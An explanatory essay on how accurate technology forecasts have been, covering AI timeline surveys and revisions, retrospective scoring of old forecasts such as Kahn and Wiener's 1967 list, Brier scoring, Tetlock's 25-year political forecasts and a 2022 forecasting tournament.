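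AI was proving such theorems about forty years before that second date. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million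 lines to 76,000.

Researchers in later rounds of the survey did not expect this either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the same question about theorems to researchers in late 2023, and the typical answer was still 22 years. For a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, it was 27 years. Todd notes that in December 2024 the median answer for a problem of that kind was about 2054, and AI solved one less than two years later.

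A median date of 2054 still allows some chance of success much sooner, so one early success does not prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. The mathematical milestones are also closely related, and a machine that reaches one will probably reach the others soon, so these misses are closer to one error than four, though a large one. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, and he calls that estimate "woefully off". Forecasting panels and tournaments made the same kind of mistake.

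The surveys also included two versions of a question about AI in general. One was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round.

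| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which AI was expected to be able to do every task moved one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five by the end of 2024. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The expected date for fusion, by contrast, moved later for much of the time that people were working on it.

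The difference between the last two columns is hard to defend. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, or very nearly, yet the dates in the latest survey are 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or that thinking about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver made them more cautious. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task typically said in 17 years. Those who were asked for the probability at fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, gave answers that implied a wait of 34 years.

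The forecasts about mathematics also don't fit the other forecasts. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2042, but did not expect them to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until 2054. It would be odd for machines to surpass mathematicians at everything and then take another twelve years to solve a problem that mathematicians were already working on. Different people answered different questions, so each person may have been consistent. But the group's dates look more like separate impressions than conclusions drawn from a single view of how AI would develop.

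The jump in 2023 suggests the same thing. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 specific tasks that the researchers had also asked about in 2022, and later for the other 11. The average change was only one year, while the date for all tasks together moved by thirteen years. People who had just seen ChatGPT seem to have changed their general outlook without changing most of the details.

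The latest survey also drew on a narrow group. Only 10% of the researchers invited replied. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Those people could see unreleased models, but they also had a commercial interest in believing that AI would advance quickly.

Some forecasts were still too early. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd estimates that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen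 in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has publicly changed its dates several times and explained why. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the single most likely year, but the forecasters' medians were somewhat later, and many readers mistook 2027 for the group's central estimate. A forecaster can consistently think 2027 the most likely year and still put more than half of the probability after 2028.

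The group forecasts a series of milestones rather than treating human-level AI as a single event. It counts a system as an automated coder if a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It counts AI as a superhuman AI researcher if a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is the closest to the usual meaning of human-level AI but goes well beyond it.

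| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI most likely to automate coding and take over its own development in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's own date "around 2030"; superintelligence in 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
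| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to later dates at the end of 2025, largely because it had improved its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a shift of roughly three to five years to improvements made since April. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also said that AI was advancing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By spring the project was moving its dates earlier again, as its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains.

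The November change was much bigger. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Eli Lifland, another member, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The main reason was an eleven-week investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, into how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

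The group turned this into a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which means AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

The group then used several methods to estimate when AI would be able to replace the researchers:

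- **Research taste,** the skill of choosing which experiments to run: continuing its recent growth in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- **Automation at Anthropic:** continuing the growth in the share of research tasks that AI does gives late 2027.
- **Productivity:** continuing the growth that employees report in their own output gives mid-2028.
- **The group's full model:** keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's finding gives a median of February 2027. It gives a later date if the simulations must also match the smaller effect that the group estimates for May 2026.

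On Lifland and colleagues' figures, there is also a 35% to 65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well but are not independent. Most rely on the same company's recent progress, so if that progress was unusual, those methods will all be wrong. The employees' reports of their own productivity are the weakest evidence. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with research moving only twice as fast, unless other things, such as waiting for experiments, now take up most of the time.

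Outsiders also cannot check the part of METR's work that matters most to the forecast. METR said it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. However, he says METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was probably not looking for reasons to find it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

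Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the group's forecasts have already gone wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the trend in METR's tests implied. This does not directly contradict METR's report, which studied only Anthropic. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures. He and METR also measured different things, since a laboratory could produce better models faster while those models still struggled with messy office work.

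The group deserves credit for moving its dates in both directions, because a forecaster who always revises the same way could have predicted the next revision and made it already. But its median moved three years in three months, which shows how much such forecasts depend on the latest evidence. The founders had no measurements of this kind. Good's "explosion" and the November forecast both depend on machines designing better machines. In 1959 Good could only suppose that this would happen, while METR has now tried to measure how fast it is happening.

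### One breakthrough or several?

Researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave separate dates for dozens of tasks, including proving theorems, playing games and folding laundry. Large neural networks, trained first on large amounts of text, then became better at mathematics, programming and writing together. If each task had needed its own breakthrough, human-level AI could not arrive until the slowest of those breakthroughs had been made.

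Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued for something like this in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build their own knowledge into the machine, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. On this view, many of the abilities that seemed to need separate breakthroughs were ones that computers could learn once they were fast enough.

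The panel behind a five-yearly Stanford study of AI also credits scaling, meaning the use of ever more data and computing power, with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises its findings. Todd made a more specific case in March 2025, arguing that four sources of progress would all keep working until 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success), giving models longer to work on each problem, and building software that lets them use tools and carry out long tasks. All four have kept working so far, and his forecasts failed mainly because these sources worked faster than he expected.

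Progress came from four sources, and at least some of them required new ideas, so it took more than one breakthrough. Reinforcement learning, for example, had existed for decades, but somebody still had to find out how to use it to make language models reason. But each of these ideas helped with many tasks at once, and the number of breakthroughs turned out to be far smaller than the number of tasks. For the designers of the nuclear aircraft, by contrast, solving one problem often made another harder.

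Other researchers think essential ideas are still missing. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that machines need a model of the world in order to plan, and that making language models bigger will not supply one. People and animals learn such a model largely by watching the world, and they use it to predict what their actions will do. Sutton, the best-known advocate of general methods, also doubts that language models are general enough. In a 2025 interview he argued that they lack a way to keep learning from their own experience. Some sceptics multiplied the chances of all the steps they thought necessary, and in one case got a probability below 1% for human-level AI by 2043.

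The mathematical results of 2026 count against the broadest version of this view. Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes far more than repeating familiar text, and researchers built a system that could do it without a new theory of the mind. Todd reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, had called a prediction of such progress "pure fantasy".

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof in Lean. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn reliably from the ones that work. Nobody can check as easily whether a company chose the right product or a manager handled a dispute well. Naam similarly argues that forecasters rely on tests whose designers favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. If progress depends on automatic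 checking, work that is hard to check might still need a breakthrough, or it might only need better ways to judge the results.

AI is further behind at physical work, which some definitions of human-level AI include. In the 2023 survey, the typical researcher thought it would be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. Forecasters have to allow for that delay if their definition covers every task, but not if it covers only intellectual work. The evidence that a few general methods work is strong for mathematics and programming, but much weaker for manual tasks and tasks whose results take months to judge.

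The Stanford panel adds that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power, so developers are turning to models that spend longer reasoning. METR's finding that AI has caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that progress no longer depends only on bigger training runs. If AI systems can also find missing breakthroughs themselves, LeCun could be right that human-level AI needs another important idea, and the AI Futures Project could still be right about the date. People still supply much of the judgement about which research is worth doing, and the November forecast depends on how soon AI matches that judgement.

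## Large collections of old forecasts, scored for accuracy

Several researchers have counted how many forecasts came true in whole collections of old forecasts, including the successes that a list of famous failures leaves out. The forecasts' success rates range from 3% to 76% across these studies, and differences in scoring rules account for much of that spread. An early study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared predictions by Americans with what happened later and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Experts in a particular technology predicted it no better than anyone else.

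### The hundred innovations of 1967

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". After the century ended, Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently. The five grades, from best to worst, were "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts met this standard.

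The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and a cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

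Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those about computers and communication were right. In each of the other eight fields, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace, the figure was about 50% or less. Albright's explanation is that in 1967 forecasters could already see computing capability rising and costs falling steadily.

Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than this result justified. They wrote that for each innovation some responsible expert would argue "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. A milder reading is that they agreed each one was very likely, which might mean a 65% to 90% chance.

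A second list in the same book supports the harsher reading. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, they must have given each of the hundred innovations a chance above 83%. When untrained people answering fairly hard general knowledge questions say they are 90% sure, they are right about 70% to 80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener's confidence was nearly right for computers and communication and much too high for everything else.

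### Why success rates run from 3% to 76%

The US Defense Department paid for a much broader study to get a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) presents the results. The project checked 310 forecasts, and a follow-up in 2012 checked 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

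Open Philanthropy then commissioned one of the same researchers, Carie Mullins, to study only long-range forecasts. Mullins registered the plan publicly before starting. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy and natural resources. The team could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

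The table compares these studies with Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts and Luu's of well-known futurists.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 about technology | The event came close to the forecast date | 38% to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
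| Mullins | 435 made ten or more years ahead | The same | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |
| Luu | Varies; 59 for Ray Kurzweil | The forecast was true as written | Kurzweil 7%, Patrick Dixon 10%, Michio Kaku 3% |

Fye and Mullins counted a forecast's timing as close if it was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years in either direction, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Mullins found that forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as those for ten years ahead (37% against 34%). But the longer forecasts were allowed much larger errors, so similar success rates do not mean similar errors in years.

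Under Mullins's rules, a forecast also fails if the event comes too early. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that armies would have a certain weapon by 2020, and a company put it on sale in 2008. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as right. Mullins would score it as wrong, because the rules treat "by 2020" as 2020 itself and accept only dates from 2014 to 2026. Kott and Perconti call their 76% far higher than Fye's 14%, but a good part of the difference may come from the scoring rules.

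Kott and Perconti took their 81 statements from five sources, one of them a thriller by an Army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior scientists employed by the US Army to judge them. They also scored generously, counting a system if it existed in any technologically developed country. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the judges who knew most about the field. This seems a reasonable way to measure whether a technology exists, but it gives little information about whether the forecaster got the date right.

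Under a looser test, a forecast passed if it had pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active, and 89% of the forecasts passed. A 1955 forecast of fusion power would have passed in most decades since, so the test cannot show whether a technology is late.

Luu was one of the stricter scorers. He gave no credit for near misses and did not score statements that something "may" happen. Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to improve at an accelerating rate, had a reputation for being right 86% of the time. That figure came from an article by Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, which counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu scored the list Diamandis cited and found four of 59 predictions correct. The correct ones tended to be modest, such as a 1999 forecast that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019.

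Luu's percentages depend on one person's judgment, and he scored only about the first half of Kaku's book. Several other futurists on Wikipedia's list made predictions too vague or too distant to score. For contrast, Luu also scored a few people who were not on the list. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of his predictions right, but most of his predictions were for only five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him because he remembered Yegge as accurate.

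*The track record of futurists seems fine* relies on more lenient scoring, which gave Asimov and Clarke an accuracy of about 50% and Heinlein about 35%, mostly for predictions at least thirty years ahead. Luu objects that these figures leave out near misses, which he would count as misses. He also found that some passages marked "unambiguously right" were not predictions, including a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

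Some disagreement between scorers seems unavoidable. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score the predictions in an Asimov article that people had already scored. The model's scores matched the human scores on seven of the ten predictions that appeared in both sets. Ten predictions are too few to show how reliable the model is. But the original project took about eight person-weeks to score three forecasters, and faster scoring would let researchers study many more.

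### The forecasts that have no error in years

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. These results seem to contradict the idea that people usually expect technology sooner than it arrives.

But nobody can calculate the error in years until the event has happened. After removing 12 extreme cases, Mullins had 423 forecasts to analyse, and only 236 of the predicted events had occurred. The finding of equal errors covers only those 236. It leaves out the other 187, though most of their dates had passed many years before. Some of the 187 predicted that a situation would stay the same, and the team did not look for a later date for these. Many of the rest were presumably too early, so the forecasts as a whole probably tended to be too early.

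The forecasts based on expert opinion, almost all of them from the 1964 RAND study, show the problem most clearly. Of the 58 that Mullins analysed, 39 had not come true. The other 19 had come true on average about six years before the forecast date, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that the experts had been too cautious.

Even some of the technologies that seemed to arrive early are doubtful cases. RAND's experts forecast that by 1984 soldiers would carry a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka, which armies had used since 1942, fits this description. The researchers suspected that the experts had meant something else, but had only the forecast's wording to go on.

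The studies are also poor at detecting overly cautious forecasts. Albright, like Kott and Perconti, gave full marks when a technology arrived decades before its predicted date. Nobody counted the technologies that arrived without appearing in any of the forecasts, though Kott and Perconti consider failing to forecast a technology just as serious a failure. Finding these omissions requires a list of what was invented as well as the old forecasts.

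### Why it is hard to learn from these studies

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed this research for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it. One reason is vague wording, as in the 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts". Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the count depends on how each city's boundaries are drawn.

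The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so the researchers had to supply their own. Mullins treated "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" as equally confident predictions. A forecaster who was right about half the things she called likely would therefore get the same score as one who was right about half the things she was sure of, even though the first may have been only slightly overconfident and the second was badly overconfident.

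Muehlhauser thinks the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Many long-range studies had no plan to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the forecasters nor their funders ever went back to check even the most famous studies. The record may therefore understate how well careful people could forecast if they expected someone to score them.

The lack of a baseline may matter most. Anyone can get a high score by forecasting things that are nearly certain, such as a world population above five billion in ten years. To judge whether 45% was a good score for Kahn and Wiener, we would need to know how many of the same hundred innovations other informed people in 1967 expected.

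Mullins constructed a baseline by supposing that a forecaster picks a year at random between 1 and 36 years ahead. He assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years. Such guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Muehlhauser was not convinced by this comparison, and real events are not spread evenly over 59 years.

Mullins's results support the conclusion that trend extrapolation, computer models and scenarios did better than this guess. Expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, which is consistent with its being slightly better than the guess, slightly worse, or the same. Mullins concluded that every method did better, but the team had tested only whether any method was significantly worse than guessing, and found that none was.

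Forecasts that continued a measured trend did best among the methods with a reasonable sample, at 49%. Fye and colleagues had also found that numerical methods predicted dates better, but that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all. In Mullins's data, however, only a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with two-thirds of those based on numerical trends.

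It is unclear how much trend extrapolation itself improved accuracy. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68% for a NASA report on space, 43% for a United Nations report on cities and 20% for another on agriculture. The spread among these rates is wider than the gap between the averages for trends and experts. Forecasters also choose methods to suit their subjects. They can extrapolate a trend only if somebody has measured one, and otherwise they often turn to experts, so experts may score lower because they get harder questions.

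### What the collections say about breakthroughs

None of these studies counted the problems that had to be solved before each forecast could come true. Fye and colleagues came closest, recording nine characteristics of each forecast, including the technology's maturity and complexity, according to New Space Economy. Only two of the nine, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

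This is only weak evidence that breakthroughs don't matter. A complex machine may need no breakthroughs, while a simple-sounding goal such as human hibernation may need several. Most of the forecasts could also be scored separately. Mullins's rules, for example, split a forecast with two parts into two forecasts, so someone who predicted two developments and got one right would score 50%, even though a project that needed both would have failed.

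The best available evidence is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other fields in several collections. Albright found this gap in forecasts from 1967. Kott and Perconti also found it in forecasts from the 1990s, which averaged 87% accuracy for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for physical ones. Forecasts about sensors scored 95%, while those about weapons that need a direct line of sight to the target, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 50%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

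This is roughly what we would expect if the timing of breakthroughs were hard to predict. As with solar power, many separate improvements kept making chips cheaper and faster, so forecasters could rely on the overall trend. They had no similar trend for hibernation, because nobody knew even a crude way to do it.

But computing also needed many inventions. The gap is between fields that had a steady trend and fields that did not, rather than between forecasts that needed few breakthroughs and forecasts that needed many. A field can have a steady trend because its problems are easy, but also because it has many parallel routes to progress, a large market that pays for research, or products that engineers can test quickly.

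Recognising a reliable trend beforehand is also harder than Albright's explanation suggests. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler traced the rise in top transport speeds from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit by the 1960s, and invited readers to imagine what came next. Luu says that Toffler often picked trends that were about to stop. The economist John Kay makes a similar point about Kahn and Wiener's list. Someone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change would have expected far more progress in transport, materials and medicines than happened, and too little only in electronics.

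A forecaster can know the trend and still misjudge what people will do with the technology. In 1998, Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Kurzweil built his forecasts on trends in computing and scored 7%, while Albright found 80% accuracy for Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts. Part of the difference is that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were broad. "Pervasive business use of computers" could come true in many ways, while many of Kurzweil's forecasts described a particular product by a particular year.

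Some forecasts outside computing failed for reasons unrelated to breakthroughs. Nuclear explosives already existed in 1967, so the main obstacles to digging with them were safety, cost and public acceptance. Kay says that automated grocery stores, also on the list, were technically feasible but that people did not want them. These failures would lower the score for fields outside computing even if scientists could predict every discovery.

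Researchers could test this more directly with existing data. Mullins's study comes with a spreadsheet of every forecast and how the team judged it, including 128 verified forecasts about technology. For each of these, engineers could count the problems that nobody knew how to solve when the forecast was made, ideally without knowing whether it had succeeded. Researchers could then compare forecasts in the same field that looked about equally far ahead. If those that required solving several such problems did worse than those that required solving one, this would be much better evidence than the gap between computing and everything else.

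## Forecasts made as probabilities and since checked

People who score old forecasts usually have to guess how confident the forecasters were. In a forecasting tournament, entrants state their confidence by giving a probability for each question. The organisers write questions that will have clear answers by set dates, and score everyone by the same formula once the answers are known.

### How the scoring works

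The Brier score is the usual formula for grading probability forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the forecaster's probability. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

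Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 if she says 70%, where lower is better. If she exaggerates, she can expect 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

A forecaster needs more than calibration to score well. If she knows that 12% of the countries on a list will acquire nuclear weapons, she can give each country a 12% chance and be perfectly calibrated, but this won't help anyone decide which countries to watch. To do better, she has to give higher probabilities to the countries that will acquire the weapons than to the others.

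Some researchers also use a logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores 2.3, one who gives 1% scores 4.6, and one who gives 0% gets an infinitely bad score. The Brier scores for the same forecasts are 0.81, 0.98 and 1.

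Long-range questions are awkward for tournaments because entrants may wait decades for a score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that feedback on threats to humanity's survival comes slowly, and that it is hard to find nearer events to stand in for the distant ones. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a 2022 tournament offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and on some questions also rewarded entrants for predicting what other entrants would say. Organisers can give the second kind of reward at once, but it rewards entrants for knowing each other's opinions, which may be wrong.

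### Political forecasts checked after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other highly educated people to estimate the chances of certain political changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

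In both rounds, forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. The 1997 round added 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border would move. Tetlock chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, but he left out candidates as unlikely as Iceland.

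The table gives average Brier scores. The "no change" rows show what someone would have scored by answering 0% every time.

| Questions and forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
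| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell on all topics as forecasts looked further ahead, but about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. At 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists also beat a harder benchmark, which assigned every candidate country the true base rate, a figure nobody could have known beforehand. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

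Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, possibly because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists have no comparably reliable account of why countries break up.

The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries went nuclear, so a few good guesses could have produced much of the specialists' lead. Tetlock and colleagues found that the lead would have grown slightly if Iran had also built a bomb.

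In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single use would have reversed the result. One outcome can't show which estimate was closer to the real risk. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes, because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing one that then happens.

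Forecasters also tended to increase their probabilities too little as the period grew. If an event has a 20% chance in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Most people who began with 10% or more gave figures for longer periods that were below what this calculation implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures.

By 1988 several countries had known how to build a nuclear bomb for decades. The specialists had to judge which other governments would want one and manage to get it, which required no breakthrough. Their success is evidence that a 25-year forecast can be informative, but someone forecasting fusion power has to judge when people will find a method that nobody has yet.

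### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had more questions about technology. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest in 2022 between 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. Over four stages of forecasting and discussion, participants had incentives to be accurate and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

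By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports large forecasting errors on both AI and green technology.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did | 2.3% | 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 |
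| Average chance given to the results on four AI tests, including the olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The superforecasters gave all four AI results low probabilities, the highest being 20.1%. As with the AI researchers' survey forecasts about mathematics, the four misses are closely related and probably amount to one large misjudgement.

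The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in every row of the table. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

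However, individual entrants did not beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extrapolating past trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and perhaps beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament is better evidence for trend extrapolation than Mullins's study of old forecasts, because the rule and the people answered the same questions. In Mullins's study, trend extrapolation may have looked good because forecasters used it on easier subjects. But the institute explains that many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both rules.

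### A standing panel on AI

In June 2025, the same institute began surveying a panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which included 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. A group of superforecasters and a sample of the public also answered.

The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

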